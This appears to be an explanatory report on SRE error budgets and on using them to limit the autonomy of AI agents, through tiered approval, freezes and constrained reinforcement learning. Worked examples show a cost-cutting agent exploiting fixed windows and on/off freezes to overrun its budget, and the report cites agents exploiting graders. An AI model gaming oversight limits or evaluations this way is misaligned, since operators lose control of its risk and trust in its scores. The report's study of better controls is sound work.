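# Error Budgets as Risk Limits for Autonomous Optimizing Agents

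## What an error budget is and how it governs risk

An error budget is the amount of failure that an online service may accumulate over a set period before its operators must stop making risky changes. Error budgets come from site reliability engineering (SRE), the discipline Google has developed over two decades to keep services such as Search, Gmail and YouTube running. They rest on the premise that it is a mistake to aim for a service that never fails.

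Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of the company's 2016 book on site reliability engineering, argues against pursuing perfect reliability on economic grounds. One further step in reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the previous one, and users soon stop noticing the difference. Someone whose smartphone works 99% of the time cannot tell a service that is 99.99% reliable from one that is 99.999% reliable. Google's *Implementing SLOs* (an SLO, or service level objective, is a reliability target) adds that change causes more outages than anything else, so a team that had promised perfection could never update its service.

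Some failure is therefore acceptable, and teams left to themselves will negotiate how much. Developers are rewarded for shipping features quickly and know how much work a release takes, while reliability engineers are rewarded for stability and know how the system behaves with real users. Google complained that the resulting compromises could rarely be proven good and might only reflect who negotiated better. An error budget replaces this negotiation with an agreed number.

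### Indicator, objective, budget

A service level indicator (SLI) is the measured quantity that stands for how well a service works. Google recommends writing it as a ratio:

SLI = good events / total events

The events might be web requests, and the good ones those that succeed, or those that return an answer within 100 milliseconds. A service level objective is the target for that indicator over a period, such as 99.9% of requests over four weeks. The error budget is whatever the objective leaves over:

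error budget = 1 − SLO

Multiplying that fraction by the number of events in the period gives the number of permitted failures. In *Example Error Budget Policy*, Thurgood (2018) uses an imaginary mobile game with an objective of 99.9%. Its budget is 0.1%, so if it receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks, 1,000 of them may fail. Google generally counts requests rather than minutes of downtime because its services run in many places at once and are nearly always up somewhere.

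The count is crude because every failed request uses up the same amount of budget, whether it is a new user's sign-up or a background check for new email. Google admits that the two are different but argues that the overall success rate is still, in many cases, a reasonable approximation. Teams can also set separate objectives for separate classes of request, say 99.99% for paying customers and 99.9% for everyone else. Deciding where to measure is harder. The server's own logs omit every request that never reached it. Code running in the user's browser gives a truer picture, but somebody has to build a system to collect the results and keep that system reliable. Two services with the same objective can therefore cause their users quite different amounts of trouble.

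An error budget is a crude measure, but it lets engineers compare different kinds of failure in the same unit. Google gives the example of an imaginary service with a four-week budget of 109,897 errors. A bad release causes 14,066 errors, or 13% of the budget, before engineers reverse it. A failed database server causes about 72,000, or 65%. The engineers should still work on the release process first, because the imagined company has two or three bad releases every year and has had only one such server failure in five years. Over time, the releases use up about twice as much budget.

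### Windows and burn rate

The window is the period over which a team counts failures, and its length determines how much failure the budget allows at once. Google Cloud's *Designing SLOs* gives the example of a 99% objective, which permits about 14 minutes of unbroken downtime over a one-day window and about seven hours over a 30-day window.

A fixed window runs from one date to another, and the budget resets to its full size when the next window begins. This suits an organization that plans by the quarter or bills by the month. However, the budget is a share of all the requests in the window, so its exact size isn't known until the window ends. Google's cloud monitoring software estimates the size by extrapolating from the traffic so far. The remaining budget can therefore rise simply because the service has become busier, according to Google Cloud's *Concepts in service monitoring*.

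A rolling window always covers the last N days, so the budget never resets. It recovers gradually as bad days leave the window and better ones replace them. Google considers this closer to what users experience, because people who suffered a large outage on the last day of a month have not forgotten it on the first day of the next. It generally recommends a rolling window of four weeks. A window of whole weeks always contains the same number of weekends, when traffic may differ.

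A team also needs to know how fast the budget is going. Burn rate, as Google's *Alerting on SLOs* defines it, is the speed at which a service uses its budget relative to its objective:

burn rate = observed error rate / (1 − SLO)

At a burn rate of 1, the budget runs out exactly at the end of the window. Google Cloud notes that the service will miss its objective if a higher rate persists. For a 99.9% objective over 30 days, a burn rate of 2 uses up the budget in 15 days, and a rate of 10 uses it up in three. A total outage has a burn rate of 1,000 and uses up the budget in 43 minutes.

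Google uses these rates to decide when to alert engineers. As a starting point, it suggests paging an engineer when a service uses 2% of its budget in one hour or 5% in six hours, and filing a ticket when it uses 10% in three days. This works badly for services that get few requests. At 10 requests an hour, a 99.9% objective allows only seven failures in 30 days, so a single failed request uses 13.9% of the budget and triggers a page.

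### The control loop

An error budget limits risk only if running out of it has consequences. At Google, product managers set the objective because they are supposed to know what users will tolerate. The monitoring system, which Google calls a "neutral third party", then measures what the service delivers. The gap between the measurement and the objective is the remaining budget. While any budget remains, developers may release new versions. When it runs out, releases stop, and engineers work on testing and on making the system more resilient.

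Errors count against the budget regardless of who or what caused them. If a network outage or data centre failure causes errors, the developers may have to release less for the rest of the quarter, even though they did nothing wrong. Google justifies this by saying that everyone shares responsibility for keeping the service up.

The loop depends on agreements made in advance. Product managers must agree that performance below the objective is bad enough to justify spending engineers' time on it. Developers must agree to reduce risk when the budget is gone, and reliability engineers must believe they can defend the objective without exhausting themselves. If they can't agree, Google advises changing the indicator or the objective until they can. The reliability engineers also need the authority to stop a launch, although Google expects developers to slow down voluntarily as the budget runs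 low, because using it up would stall their next release.

Thurgood's policy for the mobile game is a written example of such an agreement. If the game has exceeded its error budget over the preceding four weeks, the team halts all changes and releases, except security fixes and fixes for the highest-priority problems, until the service is back within its objective. The policy restricts changes because, by Thurgood's figure, they account for roughly 70% of Google's outages.

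Separate rules govern what the team works on in the meantime, and these do depend on fault. The team must work on reliability if its own bug or procedural mistake used up the budget. It may continue developing features if the cause was a company-wide network problem, another team's service when that team has already frozen its own releases, or traffic the objective was never meant to cover, such as a load test. Under Thurgood's policy, the team may also continue feature work if the monitor wrongly counted errors against the budget that affected no users, but it must work on reliability if the monitor missed errors that would have broken the objective.

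If a single incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, the team must write a postmortem, an analysis of what went wrong, even if some of the budget remains. For the game, that means an incident with more than 200 errors. The postmortem must include at least one top-priority task that addresses the root cause. If one class of outage uses more than 20% of a quarter's budget, the team must include the fix in the next quarter's plan. Disputes about the calculation, or about what to do, go to the chief technology officer.

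Thurgood says the freeze is meant to give a team permission to stop building features and repair things, not to punish it. But a simple on/off freeze is crude. Google calls it "bang/bang" control, a control engineering term for a device with only two settings, like a household thermostat that runs the furnace at full power or switches it off. Under such a rule, a team can release freely until it has used up its last allowed error, and then it can't release at all. Google recommends subtler methods, such as slowing releases or reversing recent ones when the budget is close to running out.

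### A target from above and below

Google treats an availability target as "both a minimum and a maximum". It wants a service to beat its target, but only narrowly, because a wide margin means the team has passed up features it could have launched or costs it could have cut. This differs from most limits on harm, where staying further below the limit is always better.

The other reason is that users rely on the service they actually get, whatever the published target. Google's *Service Level Objectives* gives the example of Chubby, a lock service that lets programs on many machines agree on which of them may use a shared resource. The global version of Chubby failed so rarely that engineers on other teams began to build services that assumed it would never fail. When it did, their services broke too, often in ways the public could see. Google's reliability engineers therefore deliberately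 take Chubby offline for a while in any quarter when a real failure has not already lowered its availability enough. Teams that depend on it too heavily then find out early, under controlled conditions.

*SLOs, SLIs, SLAs, oh my* (Ross and Rensin, 2017) describes another case like Chubby, a set of Google servers that existed only for testing and could be down for 48 hours before anyone had to look at them. Experimental services that used these servers gradually became important, and a few hours of downtime then caused widespread alarm. Once a quarter, the owners now give warning and then block nearly all traffic for several hours, or until something serious breaks. Afterwards they help services that should never have been on these servers move elsewhere.

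The framework therefore encourages teams to use their error budget. Google Cloud advises that if a team has a full budget near the end of a window, it may be a good time to launch something. For ordinary errors, an unused budget is a missed opportunity. More serious faults are treated differently. If a fault showed one user's private contacts to another, Google would think it right to take the whole service down. The encouragement to use the budget matters a good deal when an optimizing agent is in charge of it, because the agent looks for unused opportunities.

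### An agent with a secondary objective

In this report, an optimizing agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions to improve some measure as far as it can. An operator may give the agent a goal other than reliability, such as cutting a service's hosting bill or speeding up its releases. Keeping the service working still comes first, so that goal is a secondary objective.

Companies have begun to let agents act on live systems. Malesevic and Heiser report in *AI in SRE*, a Google blog post of May 2026, that the company's agents investigate incidents and sometimes resolve them on their own. Matt Zelesko, who leads Google's reliability teams, discusses the limits on agents in a Google podcast episode from the same year, *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE*. He wants a human in the loop whenever an agent's fix would change a live system, and says that Google allows agents to make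 only a few kinds of change there. In the white paper behind the blog post, also titled *AI in SRE*, Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues describe a risk check on every action an agent proposes. The check considers the state of the error budget, current deployments, active incidents and the time of day. The budget has a larger role for human teams, which stop releases when it runs out.

To see what the larger role would involve, consider a service with Thurgood's numbers: 1,000,000 requests and a budget of 1,000 errors every 28 days. On a normal day it produces 20 errors. An agent's job is to cut the service's running costs, and each morning it can choose to run the service lean, with fewer spare servers. A lean day saves $400 and produces 60 errors.

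Spread evenly, the budget comes to about 36 errors a day, so a normal day has a burn rate of 0.56 and a lean day has a rate of 1.68. If every day is normal, the service uses 560 errors and leaves 440 unused. Each lean day adds 40 errors more than a normal day, so the agent can run 11 lean days without exceeding the budget. Eleven lean days and 17 normal ones produce exactly 1,000 errors and save $4,400. By the reasoning of the previous pages, the budget is working as intended, because users get the reliability that the product managers chose and the company keeps the savings.

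Suppose the only control is an on/off freeze over a fixed window. The agent may run lean while any budget remains, and once the budget is gone the service returns to its normal setting. An agent that optimizes only for savings will run lean from the first day. After 16 days it has used 960 errors. Because some budget remains, it runs lean for one more day, which brings the total to 1,020 and triggers the freeze. The service still produces 20 errors on each of the remaining 11 days, so the window closes at 1,240. The service has missed its objective by 240 errors, and the agent has saved $6,800, which is $2,400 more than it would have saved by staying within the budget.

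A rolling window works better here. If the previous 28 days were all normal, the window starts with 560 errors, and 11 lean days exhaust the budget. The agent then has to wait more than two weeks, until the first lean day drops out of the window. Fixed windows also let an agent stay within budget in every window and still expose users to 1,440 errors in 28 days, by placing 11 lean days at the end of one window and 11 at the start of the next.

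A human team could exploit the rules in the same way, but it would have to choose to, and it would have to explain itself to the product managers and reliability engineers who signed the policy. The procedure depends on people at nearly every step. They agree on the objective, decide whether an urgent change is a security fix, and notice when the monitor has miscounted. The procedure also depends on people's pace of work, because a budget registers harm only after users have suffered it. Similarly, Zelesko calls availability a trailing indicator and risk a leading one. The arithmetic is the same whoever causes the errors. Which other parts of the procedure still work when an AI agent takes the risks?

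## The case for tying an agent's autonomy to the remaining budget

A human team's remaining error budget determines whether the team may release new software. People who want to extend error budgets to AI agents would keep most of the procedure but use the remaining budget to determine how much an agent may do without asking anyone.

Tying an agent's autonomy to an error budget is appealing partly because it could settle arguments about risk. GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets*, a page in the software company's handbook, quotes Google's claim that a budget "removes the politics" from decisions about how much risk to allow. Companies now have the same argument about agents. The people who want the savings ask for wider permissions, the people who answer for outages resist, and neither side has much evidence. Most teams settle for either full access or read-only access, according to *Closing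 the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a design from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Full access is dangerous because agents fail unpredictably, while read-only access wastes most of what they can do. A budget would give companies an option between the two.

Tying autonomy to the remaining budget would also let agents earn their permissions. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) argues that an agent's autonomy should depend on a measured budget rather than an "approval memo". This makes sense only if past errors help to predict future ones, and there is some evidence that they do. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) found that, in 78 coding sessions containing 52 errors, statistical models predicted the timing of errors better when they took account of the agent's earlier errors. Including this history also improved predictions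 on a benchmark with 9,017 decisions and 270 failures.

Yan and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. Their coding model also tracks errors minute by minute, so it better supports taking over from an agent that has just made a mistake than keeping a monthly tally, in which an error from three weeks ago counts as much as one from this morning.

The remaining argument is that some risks are worth taking. If the company in the earlier example permitted no failures, its cost-cutting agent could never run the service with little spare capacity. The company would give up $4,400 in savings every four weeks for reliability that its product managers never asked for. agent.ceo's *Agent Error Budgets* (2026), a marketing post for a platform that runs agents, treats an unused budget as a fault and describes giving a wider range of tasks or new tools to an agent that consistently uses less than 20%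 of its budget.

### The CASE framework

CASE divides the governance of a company's agents into four problems of different scale and borrows a discipline for each. Control theory covers the single agent, for instance, and site reliability engineering covers fleets of agents that make too many decisions for people to inspect. The error budget belongs to the fleet, and Telukunta and colleagues define it over decisions instead of requests:

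B = (1 − SLO) × N

N is the number of decisions. If a fleet makes 200,000 decisions in four weeks under a 99% objective, the budget allows 2,000 bad ones. These include hallucinated actions (those based on something the model made up), actions outside the agent's scope, policy breaches, cost overruns and ordinary failures.

Autonomy then depends on what is left of the budget:

a(t) = g(B_remaining(t))

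Here a(t) is the agent's autonomy at time t, and g can be any function that never falls as the remaining budget rises. While plenty of the budget remains, the operator expands what the agent may do alone. As the budget shrinks, people review more of the agent's decisions. When the budget runs out, the operator stops expanding what the agent may do alone.

Telukunta and colleagues believe they are the first to state this as a mechanism for governing agents, but they define it very loosely. They do not specify the shape of g, so an on/off freeze meets their condition as well as a gradual rule does. They also do not say how much autonomy an agent keeps once the budget reaches zero.

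Changing the unit also creates a problem for agents that make few decisions. The cost-cutting agent makes one each morning, so N is 28. Even a 99% objective then allows it only 0.28 bad decisions, so a single mistake is more than three times the budget. CASE's budget suits agents that handle thousands of similar cases, but an agent that makes a few large decisions needs a budget that counts the consequences, such as failed requests.

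A budget for the agent's decisions and a budget for the service's requests can also lead to opposite conclusions about how much autonomy the agent should have. If its autonomy depends on the service's budget, the agent can lose permissions because a database server failed, even in a month when all its decisions were sound, just as developers can have their releases blocked. That is reasonable as a limit on risk, but it means the agent no longer earns autonomy by its results.

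### Adding money and human attention

When an agent loses autonomy, people have to do more of the work, but CASE's error budget leaves out their time. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) includes it in an "agentic autonomy budget" of money, risk and human attention. An agent should have only as much autonomy as all three allow. Money covers computing and testing as well as the model. Risk covers the likely damage, how easily someone could reverse it, and how much of the error budget the task would use. Attention is the time people spend reviewing, approving and repairing the agent's work.

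Human attention can run out quickly. Suppose an agent makes 500 decisions a day, and all of them go to people for review when the error budget is low. At two minutes each, that is almost 17 hours of work a day, probably while the same people are dealing with whatever used up the budget.

Bhati suggests choosing the plan p with the highest value of

E[V(p)] − w₁C(p) − w₂E[L(p)] − w₃H(p)

V is the value of the changes that pass every required check, C is the money spent, L is the loss from failures, and H is the expected human attention. E marks an expected value, and the organization chooses the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. Bhati calls these resources budgets, but the formula weighs them against value instead of capping them, so a plan that promises enough value can make up for a large expected loss. Every plan must separately meet the organization's security, policy and SLO constraints, which stops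 such a plan from breaking the SLO. Bhati presents the scheme as a proposal that still needs validation.

### Google's autonomy levels

Google already has agents acting on live systems, and it gives the error budget a much smaller role. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy for agents that handle incidents. At L0, people investigate alerts and make every repair. An L1 agent investigates and suggests a cause, and an L2 agent can also make a repair once a person approves it. An L3 agent acts without approval, but only in specific, well-defined situations. An L4 agent would manage a whole incident, including trying something else if its first repair failed.

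AI Operator, the agent that responds first to alerts, works at L3 for minor incidents and at L2 for critical operations. Agents that make repairs start at L2 and move up for one kind of situation at a time, after they have reliably matched repairs that human experts have verified. The error budget has no stated role in this promotion.

The error budget matters only when an agent proposes an action, as one factor in Google's risk check. AI Operator cannot change the live system directly, so it sends a request to a separate control system called Actus. Actus does a dry run of the action, confirms that it concerns an open incident, and checks for other actions already under way. If an L3 request looks too risky, Actus downgrades it to L2 and asks a person to approve it. Engineers can also use a "red button" to pause all the agents' actions or withdraw L3 permission everywhere.

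A low budget can therefore be one reason to involve a person in a particular decision, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't say how much weight it carries. Google tells human teams to commit to using the budget to make decisions, because otherwise an SLO is just another number to report. The published account of its agents doesn't describe any such commitment.

The remaining budget should probably play only a small role in setting a repair agent's autonomy. A service's budget is often lowest during or just after a serious outage, when a repair agent is most useful. If the agent lost autonomy as the budget fell, repairs would take longer and the service would use up more of its budget. Thurgood's policy avoids this problem for human teams by exempting urgent fixes from the freeze. Tying autonomy to the budget makes more sense for an agent with a secondary objective, such as cutting costs,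 because that work can usually wait a week.

### A tiered policy for the cost-cutting agent

AWS has published a design for moving agents between tiers of autonomy. Every agent starts in a probation tier, where it can only read and list information. It can then move up through three more tiers based on a score out of 100 for its last 50 actions. To enter a tier, it must stay at least five points above the tier's lower limit for all 50 actions. This margin keeps an agent near a boundary from switching back and forth. If an agent's safety score falls below a fixed floor, it moves down immediately.

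Similar tiers could depend on an error budget. Suppose the cost-cutting agent may choose lean days without approval while more than half its budget remains. When between a quarter and a half remains, a person must approve each lean day, and below a quarter the agent may not run lean. Suppose also that the budget's window is fixed and that the agent runs lean whenever it can.

The agent chooses nine lean days on its own, which uses 540 errors, and then needs approval for any more. The other 19 days will produce at least 380 errors, so the budget has room for exactly two more lean days. An approver who does this calculation will approve only those two, and the company will get the largest saving the budget allows. If the approver agrees to every request instead, the agent will run lean for four more days and the service will miss its objective.

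| Rule over a fixed 28-day window | Lean days | Errors | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| On/off freeze | 17 | 1,240 | $6,800 |
| Tiers, approver always agrees | 13 | 1,080 | $5,200 |
| Tiers, approver forecasts the errors | 11 | 1,000 | $4,400 |
| Tiers, approver always refuses | 9 | 920 | $3,600 |

Even with a careless approver, the tiers reduce the overrun from 240 errors to 80. The rest remains because the thresholds depend only on past errors and don't account for the 20 errors a day that the service will produce anyway. The operator could set those aside at the start and let the agent use only the other 440. That would come close to an admission ledger, which counts each action against the budget before the agent takes it.

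The same thresholds work badly with a rolling window. After 28 normal days, the window contains 560 errors, so even a healthy service has only 44% of its budget left and the agent can never act alone. If the approver always agrees, the agent gets five lean days before it has to stop, with 240 errors of the budget unused.

### What anyone has measured

Google has published results from live operations, but they do not test the error budget. In an experiment, engineers dealt with incidents 10% faster when an AI system suggested a likely cause. Dashboards that AI assembles for each incident cut the time by about 44%. In both cases, people decided on the repairs. AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues give no comparable figure for it.

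Telukunta and colleagues say they have run mechanisms corresponding to all of CASE's principles, but they report no results for error budgets. Their studies of 62 publicly reported failures, 22 tools and 35 company deployments did not test whether tying autonomy to a budget reduces errors. All 35 deployments fell into the lowest of five maturity bands, while budget-controlled autonomy belongs to the highest. The deployments' scores may be too low because the researchers treated anything a company had not documented as missing.

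The idea is easy enough to program, but choosing the settings is harder. Microsoft's *Agent SRE*, a software package in public preview, rates an agent's budget as healthy, warning, critical or exhausted, and an exhausted budget trips a circuit breaker. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a related system that gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8. An anomaly cuts the score by 30%, and a normal outcome closes 1% of the gap between the score and 1. After one anomaly, a new agent would need 79 normal outcomes to get back to 0.8. By default, an agent loses permission to write after two anomalies in a row and loses all its permissions after three. Across 23 settings, it took between one and ten anomalies for an agent to lose all its permissions. Somebody has to choose among such settings, which brings back some of the negotiation that a budget was supposed to replace.

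The most specific operating figures for agent budgets come from agent.ceo, which runs six agents. After two failed deployments, one agent had used 4.8% against a budget of 3%, so the company restricted it to proven scripts for three weeks. The company says task completion rose by 12% over three months and attributes the rise to experiments that the budgets allowed. These figures are weak evidence because the company had no comparison group and was advertising its own product.

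There is little research on agents that change live systems. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) reviewed work on agents that run networks and computer systems in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, and found fairly strong evidence for agents that read and diagnose but much less for agents that make changes. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that none of the related work it reviews specifies how a running agent should move between levels of authority as conditions change.

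### Counting bad decisions

A monitor can count failed requests because servers report them, but a bad decision by an agent often looks like a success. Microsoft gives the example of an agent that approves a fraudulent transaction while the monitoring shows "all green". Similarly, if the cost-cutting agent deletes old backups to save on storage, no requests fail, the service's error budget stays the same, and nobody discovers the mistake until someone needs a backup.

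Any rule that depends on past errors works less well when those errors are discovered late. Yan and colleagues also designed a method for deciding when a person should take over from an agent, but they have tested it only in simulations. The method assumes that the supervisor sees errors promptly, and they acknowledge that errors could otherwise accumulate before anyone reacts.

Automatic grading is quick, but it sometimes rejects good work and accepts bad work. Bhati cites an OpenAI audit of 138 programming tasks that a leading model had not consistently solved. In 59.4% of them, the tests or task descriptions had serious faults that could lead a grader to reject good work. On a benchmark of very long programming tasks, researchers saw agents exploiting the grading in 13.8% of attempts. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) examined recorded scores on 174 tasks and found that far fewer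 results held up once it checked whether agents had earned them and could reproduce them.

Proponents reply that people need to check only a sample. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) includes a level of autonomy at which the agent acts alone and a person inspects some of its actions afterwards. AWS plants test cases with known answers among an agent's real work. It also caps the agent's safety score based on how often people reject its proposals, so an agent that has 30% of its proposals rejected can score no more than 70. Google has experts check a varied sample of incidents and uses their verdicts to calibrate automatic labels.

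An operator can estimate an agent's error rate by sampling its decisions, but the estimate is often imprecise. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions under a 99% objective, which allows 100 bad ones. If people grade 300 decisions at random and find three bad ones, the best estimate is that the agent has used its whole budget, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20 to about 290 bad decisions. Stricter objectives need much larger samples. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%, people would have to check about 3,000 decisions and find no bad ones.

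Automatic labels can reduce the work. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, describe a method by Zhang and colleagues that combines machine-made labels with a small number of true ones. The method calculates a lower bound on the risk, which can show that an agent has used at least a given amount of its budget. That may be enough to justify taking autonomy away, but an operator needs an upper bound to justify giving the agent more.

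Rejection rates have a different weakness, because people can reject an agent's proposals only while it has to ask for approval. As the agent gains autonomy, this evidence disappears, and someone has to look for mistakes among actions it has already taken. Telukunta and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect signals into one estimate and sending more decisions to people when the estimate is uncertain. Their approach is the most convincing version of the reply, since it keeps an agent from gaining autonomy merely because nobody has noticed its mistakes. But an agent whose work is hard to grade will need a lot of human review, even if its decisions are good.

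Some decisions are too serious for humans to review only a sample of them. *The Agentic Company OS* keeps legal commitments, large refunds and hiring decisions under separate controls, regardless of the agent's record on other work. AWS's *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends sorting actions by impact and reversibility. Under that rule, an agent needs permission for the most dangerous actions even when its whole error budget remains.

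## The case for building the limit into training: constrained reinforcement learning

Tiers, approvers and freezes restrict an agent from outside. The cost-cutting agent would still run the service with little spare capacity every day if nothing stopped it, so people have to choose the thresholds and watch the budget. The alternative is to train the agent to prefer plans that stay within the limit. Researchers have studied this problem for decades as constrained reinforcement learning.

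Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that sets the probability of each action in each state, and training changes the policy to raise the expected total reward. For the cost-cutting agent, the state could be the date and the expected traffic. The actions are to run lean or to run normally, and the reward is the money saved that day. Researchers usually model such problems as Markov decision processes, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.

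### A limit instead of a penalty

The simplest way to make an agent avoid errors is to subtract a fixed penalty from its reward for each one. Bhati's formula works this way when it weighs expected loss against value. But choosing the penalty doesn't determine how many errors the agent will make. *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car whose reward is a weighted sum of speed and crashes. The manufacturer can choose the weights, but it can't control which combination of speed and crashes the best policy will produce. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) reports that tuning such weights can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself.

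A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the two quantities apart. Each action produces a reward r and a separate cost c, and the operator states the most cost it will accept. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the standard form, which for a single limit is:

maximize J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J_r(π) is its expected total reward, J_c(π) is its expected total cost, and d is the cost limit. Most versions discount the future, so a reward or cost t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1.

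In the running example, the cost is the number of failed requests and d is 1,000. If the agent runs lean on n of the 28 days, and nothing is discounted, then

J_r = 400n and J_c = 560 + 40n

The limit caps n at 11, which saves $4,400. This problem is easy because every lean day is alike and the agent knows in advance how many errors each will cause. A real agent has to find this out as it learns, while the service's traffic keeps changing. Most algorithms for doing so work by finding a penalty for each error.

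### The price of an error

The Lagrangian of the problem combines reward and cost in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

Training subtracts the Lagrange multiplier λ, which is never negative, from the agent's reward for each error above the limit and adds λ for each error by which the agent stays under it.

The multiplier λ can enforce the limit. Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can make L as low as they like by raising λ. If the policy stays within the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to J_r. The best policy against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest J_r among those within the limit.

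Algorithms usually take the two choices in the reverse order. They solve

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of L(π, λ)

Mathematicians call this a saddle-point problem. The reverse order is convenient because, once λ is fixed, the inner problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of r − λc. Write g(λ) for the largest value of L at a given price. No policy within the limit can earn more than g(λ), so the algorithm looks for the price that makes g(λ) smallest. The slope of g is d − J_c, and moving λ against the slope gives the usual update:

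λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

The step size η sets how fast the penalty per error changes. The penalty rises when the agent exceeds the error limit and falls when the agent is below it.

For the cost-cutting agent, the Lagrangian is

L = 400n − λ(560 + 40n − 1,000) = (400 − 40λ)n + 440λ

If λ is below $10, each lean day adds to L, so the agent runs lean on all 28 days and produces 1,680 errors. If λ is above $10, each lean day reduces L, so the agent never runs lean and leaves 440 errors unused. At $10, n drops out and L is $4,400 whatever the agent does. This is the lowest value of g and equals the best saving within the limit. The $10 price is the value of one more permitted error, since 40 more would allow another lean day and save $400. Economists call this a shadow price.

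A fixed penalty therefore can't select 11 lean days. A penalty below $10 produces 28 lean days, one above $10 produces none, and one of exactly $10 leaves the agent indifferent. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that the same difficulty arises in a less simple problem. Their agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third place between them. With most pairs of reward weights, the agent neglects at least one of the two regions. If both weights are 1, every policy earns the same reward, so the agent can't use the reward to find the right one.

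A fixed penalty also goes out of date. Suppose the company sets it at $12 per error, high enough that the agent never runs lean. If hosting prices then rise and a lean day saves $500, or $12.50 per error, the agent runs lean every day. Under a constraint, the limit stays at 1,000 errors and the price per error adjusts.

At the solution, the price and the unused part of the limit satisfy a condition called complementary slackness:

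λ(J_c − d) = 0

Under the best policy, either the penalty per error is zero or the agent uses the whole limit. If more errors would increase savings, the penalty is above zero, so the best policy uses every permitted error. Google wants something similar from its human teams, which should beat their target only narrowly. But an operator who sets d at 1,000 hoping the agent will use about 700 has set the wrong limit. The same mathematics applies to limits that nobody wants the agent to use up. If the limit allows three leaks of private data a year and leaks save money, the optimal agent leaks data three times a year.

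### When a price is enough

The procedure depends on the lowest value of g equaling the best reward within the limit. Any difference between the two is a duality gap, and an algorithm that searches for a Lagrange multiplier could then settle on the wrong answer. Such gaps are common when a problem isn't convex, and a CMDP isn't convex in the policy.

Paternain and colleagues proved that the gap is nevertheless zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly inside every limit (Slater's condition). The cost-cutting agent meets Slater's condition because 28 normal days produce only 560 errors. The condition would fail if the objective were so strict that even normal running only just met it.

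The proof describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies, and any mixture of two achievable sets of frequencies is also achievable, so the problem has a hidden convexity. Kushwaha and colleagues explain that a small, fully known CMDP is therefore a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. Neural networks can represent policies only approximately, but Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting loss shrinks as the approximation improves. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) uses the same theorem for limits that give bad outcomes extra weight.

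A zero gap gives the right price and total saving, but not always the right policy. At $10, the cost-cutting agent can choose among 29 equally good numbers of lean days, 17 of which exceed the limit.

### Adjusting the price

The update rule handles this indifference by continually changing the Lagrange multiplier. Suppose the multiplier starts at zero, the step size is 0.01, and the agent chooses its best plan for each four-week window given the multiplier's current value.

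| Window | Price per error | Lean days | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.00 | 28 | 1,680 |
| 2 | $6.80 | 28 | 1,680 |
| 3 | $13.60 | 0 | 560 |
| 4 | $9.20 | 28 | 1,680 |
| 5 | $16.00 | 0 | 560 |
| 6 | $11.60 | 0 | 560 |

If this continues, the agent averages 11 lean days and 1,000 errors per window over the long run, although in each window it runs lean either every day or never. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the price keeps changing while the agent works, the long-run average meets the limit with probability one, and the reward falls short of the best possible by an amount that shrinks as the step size does. But stopping the process and keeping the latest policy doesn't work, because that policy may be one of the extremes. They therefore train the agent for a range of prices and keep updating the price after deployment, so that it tracks how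 much the agent has exceeded its error budget so far.

Updating the price more often brings the result much closer to an error budget. If the price is updated daily, based on the difference between that day's errors and an allowance of 1,000/28, or about 36, the agent mixes lean and normal days. Once the price has reached $10, any 28 consecutive days contain exactly 11 lean ones, which satisfies even a rolling window. Each error above the allowance raises the price by the step size, η dollars, so moving it from zero to $10 takes about 10/η excess errors. That is 100 errors with a step size of 0.1, and 1,000, a whole extra budget, with a step size of 0.01. An operator who can estimate the final price should start near that value.

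*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains the swings by treating the update of the penalty weight (the Lagrange multiplier) as a controller, like the one that holds a furnace at a set temperature. The usual update responds only to the running total of past excess over the limit, which is known as integral control. This total grows as long as the agent is over the limit, so the penalty weight keeps rising even after the excess has begun to shrink, and then stays high for too long.

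Their remedy is PID control, which adds a proportional and a derivative term. After each round of training, the algorithm measures the cost J_c and calculates:

- the current excess, Δ = J_c − d
- the accumulated excess, I ← max(0, I + Δ)
- any increase in cost since the last round, D = max(0, J_c − previous J_c)
- the new price, λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D)

The operator chooses the three K values, and setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the usual method. The proportional term reacts immediately to overspending. In the table, K_P = 0.005 would raise the price by $3.40 to $10.20 after the first window, so the agent would stop running lean one window sooner. The derivative term can raise the price when costs are climbing but still below the limit. Google's burn-rate alerts serve a similar purpose for people. No choice of K would hold this agent at 11 lean days when it plans a whole window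 at one price, because it switches completely at $10. PID control suits neural-network policies that shift gradually during training, and it damped the oscillations in simulated robot tasks.

### Limiting each change to the policy

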